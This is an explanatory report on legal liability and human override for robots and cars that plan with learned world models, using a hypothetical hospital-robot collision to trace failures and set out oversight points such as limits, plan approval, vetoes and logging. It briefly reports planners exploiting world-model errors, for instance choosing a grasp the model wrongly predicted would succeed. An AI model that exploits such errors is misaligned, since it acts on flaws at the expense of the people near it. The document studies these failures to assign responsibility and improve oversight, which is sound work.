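# Liability and human override for AI systems that plan with world models

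## What a planning system is and who builds and runs it

A planning system is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting the results of possible actions. Its two main parts are a world model and a planner. The world model is learned, and it predicts how an environment will change if the system takes a given action. The planner compares possible action sequences by their predicted results and picks one. Engineers put these systems into delivery robots, warehouse arms and cars, which are heavy enough to injure people.

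When one of these systems injures someone, the law has to settle liability, meaning who must pay for the harm or answer for it. Override means any human act that blocks, stops, changes or reverses what the system does. Liability and override affect each other, because a court looking for carelessness will ask who could have stopped the machine, and a company that expects to pay will care who can stop it. Who is liable and who can override the system depend on how the machine chooses an action and which company supplied which part of it.

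### What goes into a world model and what comes out

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a position paper from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it very broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next. Companies use the term even more loosely. They apply it to both video generators and 3D scenes that a viewer can walk through, as the Chinese car-industry outlet Gasgoo points out in *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026).

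A narrower definition is more useful for questions of liability, because it picks out the predictions that a machine acts on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, count only learned models that predict the consequences of actions. The current state and a candidate action go in, and a prediction of the next state comes out. In their notation, an encoder $e$ condenses the history $h_t$ of observations and past actions into an internal state $z_t = e(h_t)$. At its simplest, the model then gives the probability of each possible next state:

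$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the candidate action and $z_{t+1}$ is the next internal state. The full version also predicts the resulting sensor readings, a reward for progress on the task, a safety cost, and a marker for events such as the end of the task. A given model may not predict all of these.

A language model, by contrast, predicts what comes next in a text. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), explains the difference in terms of what happens if someone moves an object or opens a door.

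The internal state is a learned summary of what the sensors have picked up so far, so a person behind a wall may be missing from it. In some systems it is a map of occupied space, which an engineer can inspect, while in others it is a long string of numbers that nobody can read directly. Some models keep only what helps to predict the reward, and Wang and colleagues warn that a summary good enough for the task may still omit a fact that matters for safety.

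### One planning cycle

A common way to plan with a world model is a loop that engineers call model predictive control. It runs like this:

1. The sensors record the surroundings and the machine's own position.
2. The encoder turns that record, often together with a few earlier ones, into the internal state. Many systems also encode a picture of the goal.
3. The planner draws a set of candidate action sequences and runs each one through the world model, feeding every predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction. Engineers call the result a rollout.
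4. A cost function gives each rollout a number, for example the distance between its predicted end state and the goal.
5. The planner settles on a low-cost sequence, and the machine carries out the first action or the first few.
6. The sensors take a new reading, and the planner starts again.

No planner can try every possible action sequence, so step 3 is a search. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), a paper on faster planning hardware, describes the cross-entropy method, a popular way to search. The planner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over action sequences and draws a batch from it. It scores the batch, shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring sequences and draws again. After several rounds the distribution has narrowed around sequences that score well.

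Planning even a small problem can require many predictions. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a study of planning from 3D sensor data, the planner runs 30 rounds, drawing 300 candidate action sequences in each round and keeping the best 30. One plan therefore requires 9,000 sequences of five actions each, or 45,000 predicted steps. The agent then executes the whole plan, which takes 25 steps in its environment, before it plans again from a new observation.

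Two of those settings would matter a lot in a machine that works near people. The first is the cost function, which covers only the last predicted step, so a collision halfway along a path adds nothing to the cost unless it changes where the path ends. Designers can add a penalty for collisions along the way, but it works only on collisions that the world model predicts. The second is how often the machine replans. An agent that completes 25 steps before replanning acts on older information than one that replans after every step.

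Some newer robots merge the parts of a planning system. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes how the company's humanoid robot, NEO, uses a world model to generate a video of the intended future from a written instruction and a camera frame. A second network works out which movements would lead from each frame to the next, and the robot performs them. NVIDIA goes further with what *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls world-action models, which start from a video or world model and output both a forecast of the scene and the robot's actions. Such a design may leave an investigator with no list of rejected alternatives after an accident, because the system never compared any.

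### Whether the model is running when harm occurs

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model, and whether the model is running when an accident happens depends on which use it is put to.

When a system plans at run time, the loop above runs while the machine works. The model is therefore in use when harm occurs, and its prediction is one of the causes. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) describes such a design, X-Mind, which generates future traffic scenes, including the movement of obstacles, before the car's software makes a driving decision.

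A developer can also train a driving policy or other controller inside the world model. The company comma did this for *openpilot 0.11*, driver-assistance software it released in 2026. Comma trained a world model with two billion parameters on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It then trained a much smaller network, the driving policy, by having it drive inside the world model. Only the policy steers the customer's car, so the world model is not running when harm occurs, although the policy may have learned the world model's errors.

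The third use is testing. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate camera and laser-sensor data for events too rare to collect on the road, such as tornadoes or a stray elephant (Waymo, 2026). Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, has built a similar tool, Apollo World. According to Gasgoo, older simulators replay a recorded drive, and the other cars cannot react. If a new software version changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the surrounding traffic carries on as before, which makes the test unrealistic. A world model can make the traffic respond. The alternative is road testing, and Baidu says each software version goes through more than 700,000 km of it with a safety operator before carrying passengers.

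A testing model does not control the vehicle. It would be evidence in a lawsuit, because someone approved the vehicle partly on its results. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the testers kept the testing model separate from training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast and still pass a test run in the same model.

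The name of a product such as the Nio World Model, from another Chinese carmaker, does not show whether the company intends it for training or for planning in the car. ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO’s World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025) described its foundation version as a model for training, separate from the one in the vehicle. According to Lebanon24's *ثورة في عالم السيارات.. نيو تكشف عن تقنيات ذكاء اصطناعي جديدة*, the third generation, which Nio presented in late November 2026, forecasts how the traffic scene will develop and plans the car's movement. A claimant would have to find out what was running in the car.

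### Language-model agents

Software agents that run on a language model are a borderline case. Such an agent takes a task, writes out steps, calls a tool such as a browser or a payment service, reads the result and revises its steps. This resembles the planning cycle, but the agent may have no separate component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Any forecasting then happens in the same network that proposes the action. Wang and colleagues, whose own subject requires predictions conditioned on actions and a traceable path from prediction to consequence, treat these agents as a neighbouring field. An agent that forecast the result of each possible click and chose by comparing the forecasts would probably meet those requirements, while one that simply writes its next step would not. The legal questions still overlap, and court cases and bills about language-model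 agents are already the nearest precedents for robots.

### How far the technology has come

Zhang and colleagues use "planner" for any system that turns an observation and a goal into actions. In July 2026, they rated planners the least mature kind of world model, behind those that render images and those that simulate how a scene behaves. They found that some driverless cars and warehouse robots worked reliably within limited settings, while most robot demonstrations were still short, narrow tasks in laboratories. They also found no benchmark good enough to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

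Driving is the most advanced application. According to Baidu, by November 2026 Apollo Go operated in 28 cities and had covered more than 240 million km with no human driver. This is strong evidence that driverless cars work at scale, but weaker evidence for run-time planning with a world model, since Baidu presented its own world model as an examiner. Nio's system is a closer example of such planning. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars* covers an update for cars up to four years old, but the system provides driver assistance, not full self-driving.

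In robotics the models have only recently become easy to obtain. On 11 November 2026 the AI company Runway released Praxis-1, a model with 27 billion parameters that predicts video and actions together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). Smaller models can already run on a robot's onboard computer. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a version of its open Cosmos 3 model that does this and controls the robot 15 times a second.

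### The parties, and a hospital robot

The Praxis-1 release also shows how the work divides among companies. Runway developed the model, and its launch partners build a legged humanoid for heavy lifting, an industrial arm and a warehouse packing station. The licence lets anyone use the model commercially, so other firms can put it into products that Runway has never examined. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* names five kinds of organisation that may be involved in one robot, from the world-model provider to the organisation that operates the finished system. It argues that the operator must still understand the whole product well enough to judge its risks, however many suppliers there are.

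Suppose a hospital uses wheeled robots to carry medicines between the pharmacy and the wards. A robotics company built the robots around a world model that it licenses from a software firm. One overseer watches several robots at once from a control room in another building. A robot is travelling down a corridor where a bed stands against the wall. A nurse is behind the bed, out of reach of the robot's sensors, and the world model predicts a clear path. The nurse steps out, the robot brakes too late, and the collision breaks the nurse's wrist. The overseer is looking at another robot that is stuck at a lift.

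| Party | Role | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| World-model developer | Trains the model that predicts what happens next | The software firm that licenses out the model |
| Planner developer | Writes the part that compares action sequences, and the costs it uses | The robotics company, which wrote its own planner |
| Integrator | Combines models, sensors and hardware into a working product | The robotics company again |
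| Hardware maker | Builds the body, brakes and sensors | The supplier of the wheeled base and its laser scanner |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use and decides where it runs | The hospital |
| Overseer | Watches the system and steps in | A hospital employee in the control room |
| User | Gives the system its tasks | The pharmacist who sent the medicines |
| Bystander | Takes no part in running the system but may come to harm | The nurse |

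*Policy Library CBF* (2026), a robotics paper motivated by Toyota's hospital delivery robot Potaro, simulates a robot with a top speed of 2.85 metres per second and an acceleration limit of 1.7 metres per second squared. At top speed, the robot needs about 1.7 seconds and 2.4 metres to stop. If the nurse steps out closer than that, the robot cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately, and a remote overseer cannot stop it in time either. Only passing the bed more slowly would have helped. Stopping is not always safe either, since a robot that halts in a narrow corridor can block a stretcher.

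Zhang and colleagues list questions an investigator would ask several of these parties. Did the deployer run the system outside the operating conditions in which its makers tested and approved it? Did the person in charge have enough information to override it? Did the hardware maker supply sensors that the model could not handle?

### Four kinds of liability

The nurse's lawyer would have several legal routes to compensation.

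Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital might be negligent if it knew that beds often hid people from the robots and did nothing about the robots' speed.

Under product liability, those who make or sell a product are responsible for harm caused by a defect in it. Here the claim would be against the robotics company and perhaps its suppliers, and the parties would argue over whether a robot that treats an unseen space as empty is defective.

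Strict liability is liability for harm that does not require proof of carelessness. Many legal systems apply it to especially dangerous activities and to at least some product defects, so it overlaps with product liability.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong done by someone acting on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. If the overseer carelessly ignored an alarm, the hospital could owe compensation even if its managers had done nothing wrong. A visitor with a broken wrist could sue the hospital, but the nurse also works there, and in many places workers' compensation would replace a suit against the employer.

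## How a harmful plan is traced to its cause

The collision in the hospital corridor has several possible explanations. The software firm may have trained its world model on corridors where nobody stood behind a bed. The robotics company may have written a cost function that favoured speed, or the brakes may have been worn. Each explanation points to a different defendant, so an investigator has to find where in the planning cycle the trouble began.

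To trace a failure, Wang and colleagues divide the cycle into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, prediction (their term is "dynamics and imagination"), evaluation and planning, action and control, and feedback and update. They assign the failure to the earliest stage at which something that safety depends on went wrong. Suppose the training data had no examples of fast driving past a parked bed, so the model predicted the result badly, the planner ranked the fast route first, and the robot hit someone. They would call this a data failure, because the later stages only passed the error along.

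The rule is a tool for engineers, but a court can hold several parties liable at once, including one that should have caught another's mistake. Wang and colleagues also accept that many accidents leave too little evidence to identify a single starting point.

### The six stages in the hospital corridor

Data and observations include the recordings used to train the model and the sensor readings on the day. If the people who collected the recordings always drove slowly past beds, the model's predictions for passing them at full speed are guesses. The software firm controls the training data, as does the robotics company if it added any. Sensor readings can also arrive late. At 2.85 metres per second, a robot moves 57 cm in the 0.2 seconds it takes a delayed scanner reading to arrive. The scanner's supplier or the integrator would be responsible for the delay. The hospital can also cause a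 failure, for example by buying taller beds after the robotics company finished its tests.

In a failure at the state and memory stage, the readings are correct but the internal state leaves out something important. The scanner may have detected the nurse walking behind the bed five seconds earlier, but the state no longer includes this. Or the scanner may never have detected the nurse, and the state represents the unseen space as empty instead of unknown. The scanner gives the same reading whether or not a nurse is hidden in the corridor, although the two situations call for different speeds. The software firm trained the encoder that builds the state, while the robotics company decided how many past readings to feed into it and where to mount the scanner.

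In a prediction failure, the model has the current state right but predicts badly what will happen next. It may have the nurse in the right place but predict that the nurse will stand still, or give a very low probability to a step that people often take. This stage belongs to the software firm. A good accuracy score would not clear the firm, because in research cited by Wang and colleagues, a model's accuracy at predicting the next step did not reliably indicate how well a machine performed when it planned with that model.

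A fault in evaluation or planning leads to a bad choice despite a correct forecast. Suppose the robotics company's cost function adds one point for each second of travel and 1,000 points for a collision, and the planner minimises the average cost. Passing the bed quickly saves two seconds but carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision. The collision risk adds one point to the average and the time saved removes two, so the planner picks the fast route. A speed limit near blind spots would have ruled it out. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a limit on average cost can permit a few severe accidents.

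Action and control failures occur when the machine does not carry out a sound plan. For example, the robot receives a command to slow down, but its worn brakes respond late. The supplier of the wheeled base might be held responsible, or the hospital if it skipped maintenance. If the brakes did what the command required but the robot slid on a wet floor, the model mispredicted the effect of braking. That error began at the prediction stage, or at the data stage if the training recordings had no wet floors.

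Feedback and update failures begin after an earlier journey. Suppose that last week the overseer stopped a robot just before it reached a bed, but the log recorded the planner's intended action instead of the stop. A model retrained on that log would learn that driving quickly past beds ends safely. A badly recorded override can therefore make a later accident more likely. The company that ran the retraining would be responsible, and perhaps the hospital too if it accepted the new version without testing it.

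### Why planning magnifies model error

A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This favours both plans whose true cost is low and plans whose cost the model has underestimated.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have the same true cost $c$. The model predicts the cost of plan $i$ as

$$\hat c_i = c + \varepsilon_i$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The model is right on average about every single plan. But the lowest of 100 such predictions is, on average, about $2.5s$ below $c$, according to the formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give for the extremes of normal samples. If $c$ is 10 and $s$ is 1, the planner picks a plan with a predicted cost of about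 7.5 and pays 10.

The gap grows as the search considers more plans. Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated a gap of $1.54s$ for ten options in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. For 9,000 independent plans, the formula gives about $3.8s$.

The effect does not depend on normal errors or equal costs. Let $j$ be the plan that the planner chooses and $b$ the plan that is truly cheapest. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof, which in terms of costs is:

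$$c_j - \hat c_j \;\ge\; c_b - \hat c_j \;\ge\; c_b - \hat c_b$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a lower true cost than $b$, and the second because no plan has a lower predicted cost than $j$. If the predictions are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen plan's true cost exceeds its predicted cost, therefore averages zero or more.

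The gap is largest when all the plans have the same true cost. When one plan is clearly better than the rest, the planner is more likely to choose it for the right reason, and the gap shrinks. Errors shared by all the plans also do less damage. If the model overestimates the floor's grip by the same amount for every plan, all the predictions shift together and the ranking stays the same. The 9,000 sequences in a real search resemble one another, so $3.8s$ is probably too high.

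A developer cannot rely on average accuracy to avoid liability, because its model may be well calibrated over all plans and still understate the risk of the plans that machines carry out.

Prediction errors can grow larger in longer plans, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theoretical limit on the gap between predicted and real reward that grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the error per step. Errors can also grow much faster than that. A model that adds 1 cm of error at every step is 50 cm off after 50 steps, but if each step instead multiplies the existing error by 1.1, an initial error of 1 cm becomes about 1.2 metres over the same 50 steps.

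World models differ in how quickly their errors grow as they forecast further ahead. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models in simple simulated environments. One made good short forecasts, but its error grew exponentially as the forecasts lengthened, while the other three lost much less accuracy. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward planners predicted with the reward they received. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when it looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. The researchers expected some optimism because of how they had trained the model's estimate of long-term reward. They found no evidence that adding a stronger optimiser to a sampling planner increased this optimism.

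### Measured failures

Some experiments separate the planner's mistakes from the model's. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, took simulated robot tasks that a planner had failed and used the planner's own cost function to score a plan known to work. If the working plan scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise the scoring was at fault, because it had ranked a failing plan at least as high as a working one.

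In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, most failures came from the search. On recordings that neither of the two world models had trained on, the known plan scored better than the planner's own candidates in 29 of 34 failures with one model and in 23 of 28 with the other. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known plan never scored better. The researchers then tested whether the cost function was at fault by measuring how well it separated success from failure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on what happened in the simulator and 0.54 on the model's predictions, so the fault lay in the predictions.

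Whether a harmful plan came from a failed search or from bad forecasts would decide whether the planner developer or the world-model developer pays. It also affects the remedy, since a search four times larger clearly helped only where the search was the problem. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, a method that averaged action sequences from stored demonstrations without using the model solved 127, while methods that used the model to choose among those sequences solved at most 87.

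An integrator can change why a system fails without altering its planner. When Jia and colleagues stored the block-pushing models' numbers at lower precision, a common way to fit a model onto a small computer, the cause of the failures shifted from search to scoring. A robotics company that compressed the software firm's model in this way would have trouble blaming the firm for the forecasts.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one decision and kept everything else the same. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In one case, the extra rounds cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. All the changes came from a single scene, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

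*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a more physical example. The model predicted that a robot gripper which had missed a cube would pick it up anyway, and the planner exploited the error. Retraining on the failed attempts raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. A company that collects failures and retrains on them can therefore remove part of the problem, and a claimant could ask why a defendant had not done so.

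Perfect forecasts do not guarantee good decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that handle both images and text an optional simulator for trying out actions first. The four tasks that required action were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating a 3D scene, handling objects with a robot arm and solving a box-pushing puzzle. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct.

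Average success fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. The largest drop was from 35% to 27%. One model used the simulator in 7% of tasks and another in more than 99%. When the researchers required a simulation before every action, results got worse. Agents often got stuck in loops of planning without acting. The best performer, GPT-5, gained one percentage point, and newer models may do better. In the six-stage scheme, these failures belong to evaluation and planning, so a firm that supplied the simulator would have a strong defence.

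### When the test environment is wrong

A system can do well in simulation and fail in the real world because of sensor noise, bad lighting, wear or unexpected human behaviour. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. Testing a system in the same learned simulator it trained in can hide the gap. A car that learned to drive too fast in rain from a faulty model can still pass a test in that model, and a hospital robot would pass if nobody in its model ever stepped out from behind a bed.

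Learned simulators tend to overestimate how well robot controllers perform. In *DreamTrue* (2026), researchers fed 240 recorded action sequences from robot controllers into several world models and compared the generated videos with a conventional simulator. The baseline models showed failed grasps as successes. The overestimate was largest for the weakest controllers. On the line the researchers fitted to those results, a controller that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. Further training cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared simulated runs with runs on real robots and found that both world models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality.

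Other results are more favourable. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six robot controllers had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across 18 controllers, each with 20 real-world trials. These results are good reasons to use a world model for ranking controllers, but weaker reasons to trust its safety figures, because a simulator that added ten points to every success rate would still have a perfect correlation. The benchmark *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model reproduces the kinds of mistake a controller makes, and whether success drops under the same conditions as in the reference environment. For the hospital, a test that captured the drop in safety beside a parked bed would be more useful than an accurate average.

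### The Stanford account of physical liability

Zhang and colleagues explain in their Stanford policy brief why physical systems make liability harder. A person decides what to do with a language model's words, but a machine may act on a world model's picture of its surroundings without a person deciding first. They note that software agents already raise this problem, and that existing law was designed for complex products with several contributors. World models add a learned layer of judgement about the environment, which makes it harder to trace an injury to a particular act.

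In their view, responsibility remains but depends on different facts, such as whether the deployer kept to tested settings, whether the operator knew enough to step in, and whether the hardware provider's sensors suited the model. In the hospital case, these questions cover the hospital, the overseer and the scanner's supplier, but not the software firm or the robotics company's planner, where the state, prediction and planning failures arise.

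Another argument in the brief does apply to the software firm. Zhang and colleagues say that governance of language models has mostly concerned what a system generates, while governance of agents concerns what a system may do. World models require a third check, on whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use, because any fault in that environment affects every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. A hospital robot could stay in its permitted corridors and under its speed limit and still be dangerous because its model does not represent people hidden from view.

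It is hard to prove that a world model is valid because no adequate benchmark exists. The brief therefore recommends that existing safety regimes keep requiring field tests until better methods are available. Until then, there is no accepted standard that a claimant could use to show that the software firm fell short, or that the firm could use to show that it complied.

One of the authors, Fei-Fei Li, is co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which sells world models, and Stanford's institute has received money from NVIDIA and Google. The authors disclose both facts and say that no outside body controlled the research. Their view that a rigid rulebook would be premature suits such companies, but the independent checks they demand on learned environments would cost those companies money.

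### What investigators need from the records

To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs records from each point in the cycle. The list includes:

- the scene as the sensors recorded it, with the time of each reading
- the internal state that the encoder produced
- the plans that the planner rejected, with their predicted results and costs
- the chosen action and the command that reached the motors
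- any human intervention, with its time and what the overseer's screen displayed
- the versions of the model, planner and control software

Stanford Law School also recommends recording the decisions of any separate safety layer, and keeping records of near misses as well as accidents. A safety layer needs its own sensors to be much use as a check, since one that relies on the same blocked camera view as the planner will approve the same mistake.

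With these records, the stages leave different signs:

| Where the error began | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | A late, missing or wrong reading, or no comparable scene in the training data |
| State and memory | Correct readings, but a state that leaves out the nurse or treats the unseen space as empty |
| Prediction | A correct state, but a forecast that does not match what happened |
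| Evaluation and planning | A forecast that included the danger, or a safe plan that the planner never tried |
| Action and control | A command to slow down that the wheels did not follow |
| Feedback and update | An earlier software version that slows down on the same readings |

Jia and colleagues point out that planners do not normally record whether a good plan was among their candidates. Their method suggests how to investigate without that record. The investigator could restore the exact software and the recorded state, then score a plan that passes the bed slowly. If it scores better than every plan the robot considered, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the investigator can apply the cost function to what actually happened. If the function still rates the collision as a good result, it is badly written, but if it rates the collision as terrible, the forecasts were probably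 at fault. The method is less certain outside a simulator, because nobody can rerun the accident to confirm that the slow plan would have worked.

Storing every rejected plan may be impractical. A planner that tries 9,000 sequences per plan and replans once a second would produce about 259 million sequences in an eight-hour shift. A company could instead keep the software version, the internal state and the random numbers used in the search, and regenerate the sequences later.

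The EU AI Act requires much less detail. Under Article 12, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and support monitoring after sale and during use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match. Companies that supply or deploy high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A robot maker could probably comply without storing the internal state or any rejected plan, and a nurse who sued a year later might find that the logs had been deleted. Missing evidence can also weaken the company's defense, because under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive a court can order disclosure and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply.

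Even a complete log may leave the cause uncertain when the internal state is a long string of numbers, because the investigator cannot tell by reading it whether it included the nurse. The investigator can train a small program, called a probe, to detect people from the same kind of state. A positive result shows that the information was there, but the planner may not have used it. The investigator can also change the recorded readings, for example by adding a visible nurse, and see whether the plan changes. This tests how the system reacts to a nurse it can detect, but not what the state contained on the day.

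Uncertainty about the cause matters most when different companies control the possible causes. If an investigator cannot tell whether the state or the forecast was bad, the software firm is usually answerable for both, although it may argue that the robotics company gave the encoder too little history. Whether the forecast or the cost function caused the harm matters more to the nurse's claim, because the software firm controls the forecast and the robotics company controls the cost function.

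## Where a person can block or stop a plan

People had several chances to step in before the hospital collision. Weeks earlier, the managers could have set a lower speed limit for corridors with parked beds. The overseer could have rejected the route before the robot left the pharmacy, vetoed the fast pass beside the bed, or stopped the robot when the nurse stepped out. The danger became easier to see as the collision came closer, but there was less time to act on it.

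| Point of intervention | What the person must see | Time available | Cost in speed and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Where the robot will run, and what went wrong before | Days or weeks | A strict limit slows every trip, but nobody has to watch |
| Approving a plan | The route, its predicted results and the main alternatives | As long as the robot can wait | The robot stands idle until someone answers |
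| Vetoing one action | The next movement and the hazard it creates | Often a second or two | Someone must watch all the time |
| Stopping the machine | A sign of trouble, even without its cause | The same as for a veto, or longer if harm builds slowly | The task fails, and the robot may block a corridor |
| Reversing the result | What the robot did and how things stood before | Until the result becomes permanent | Staff do the work twice, and an injury remains |

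### Limits set in advance

The philosophy paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot supervise autonomous agents only by reacting to what they do. Approving every action removes the autonomy that was the reason for using the agent, while reviewing only the overall results catches harm after it has built up. In the paper's example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision.

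They propose adding "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person in charge of it, called the principal, writes down its purposes, the boundaries of what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the escalation triggers, which are conditions for handing control back to a person. For the hospital robot, the purpose is to deliver medicines, and a boundary might be a speed limit of 1 metre per second beside a parked bed. A consideration might be that patients' safety comes before punctuality, and a trigger might be a blocked scanner. After each period of use, the principal compares the robot's records with this document and revises it.

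The method can fail in four ways, and Baum and colleagues say who must answer for each:

- **Specification failure.** The document is incomplete or unsuitable, for example because the hospital forgot about beds. The principal answers for this.
- **Translation failure.** The system cannot turn a sound instruction into a form that the agent can use, so "slow down where people may be hidden" becomes a speed limit at corridor corners only. The provider of the system answers.
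- **Compliance failure.** The agent has a usable limit and breaks it. The provider answers for this too.
- **Inspection failure.** Nobody checks the records properly. The principal answers if staff skipped the check, and the provider if the system's records are too poor to check.

Baum and colleagues use "answer" to mean owe an explanation to the people affected, even without fault. The principal and the provider can each owe a full explanation for the same accident. Baum and colleagues leave the question of who pays compensation to the law.

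One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. A hospital could write a good document and schedule regular inspections while its robots behave exactly as before. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that limits written as reasons are visibly different from a box-ticking list, that inspecting patterns of behaviour is different from filing records, and that the principal must answer for harm however good the paperwork looks. They say this makes an illusion easier to detect but does not prevent it. Their reply depends on outside scrutiny, because a hospital that both writes the limits and inspects the logs has little reason to expose its own failures. A claimant's lawyer could ask for evidence that inspections had ever changed a limit.

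Two other restrictions affect physical robots. Baum and colleagues developed their theory for a single human principal and say it needs further work before it covers institutions such as hospitals. They also think deployed agents do not yet meet their requirements. If those requirements are necessary and current systems cannot meet them, they think high-risk uses should wait.

### Written rules inside a planner

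*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner can enforce written limits. Its Legislated Planner controls a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid to the opposite side. At first, the rules forbid the centre cell, which lies on the direct route. A yellow sign requires the robot to take the cube to a checkpoint cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre, the sign then turns green and the robot may use the centre cell. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the robot must freeze.

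For each candidate push, the world model predicts the next state, and probes read the cube's predicted position from it. A rule engine checks that position against the rules, which the researchers wrote in a logic that handles exceptions and conflicts. The planner then deletes any push that would break a rule. Obstacle avoidance alone could not do this, because whether an action is legal can depend on what happened earlier, as the team notes in its own summary, Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026).

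The researchers ran eight tasks in 50 variations each, or 400 trials per agent. The Legislated Planner obeyed the rules in 64.7% of trials, compared with about 11% for the same planner without rules. The robot moved the cube into the centre on 7.4% of the decisions where it could have when the sign forbade it, and on 53.5% when the sign allowed it. The Legislated Planner reached its goal in 66.2% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained planner, partly because a violation froze the robot.

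A third agent penalized each violation as the equivalent of 6.7 cm of lost progress instead of ruling violations out. It reached the goal in 95.8% of trials, but the cube stayed completely clear of the centre in only 44.8%, compared with 65.5% for the Legislated Planner. A robotics company makes the same choice when it enters a safety limit in the cost function as a penalty.

Two gaps between law and action explain much of the remaining disobedience and much of the disagreement about how to count it. The first, which Waldner and colleagues call the grounding gap, is the difference between the world and the facts the rule engine receives. The cube's predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, about a quarter of a cell, and in one action in a hundred by at least 19 cm, more than a cell. Because of these errors, the engine approved pushes that put the cube in the forbidden cell. When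 given the cube's exact position, the same planner obeyed in 93% of trials. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised obedience from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often.

The second, the ontological gap, lies between a legal conclusion and a physical limit. "Keep out of the centre cell" could apply to the cube's midpoint or to every part of it. It could also cover the cube's whole path or only where it comes to rest. When the researchers scored the same trials under these readings, the Legislated Planner's compliance with that rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. An engineer who chooses among the readings is interpreting the law, perhaps without noticing. For the hospital, "keep one metre from beds" would need to specify whether the metre is measured from the robot's centre or its bumper.

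The rule check took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, so legal reasoning need not slow a robot down much. Planning took 12.5 seconds per action, which is tolerable for a task with a cube on a table, but a hospital robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would cover almost 19 metres in that time. The experiment shows that written rules can steer a world-model planner, but only in one simulated scene, where the researchers supplied the sign's changes from the simulator's ground-truth data.

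### Approving a plan

An approver needs to see the proposed plan and enough independent information to question it. If the control-room screen shows only the world model's forecast, the approver sees a clear corridor and not the nurse who is in it. A live view from a ceiling camera would give the approver a reason to reject the plan. It is also easier to review a few risky plans carefully than hundreds of routine ones. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on agent liability, suggests approval steps for high-risk actions.

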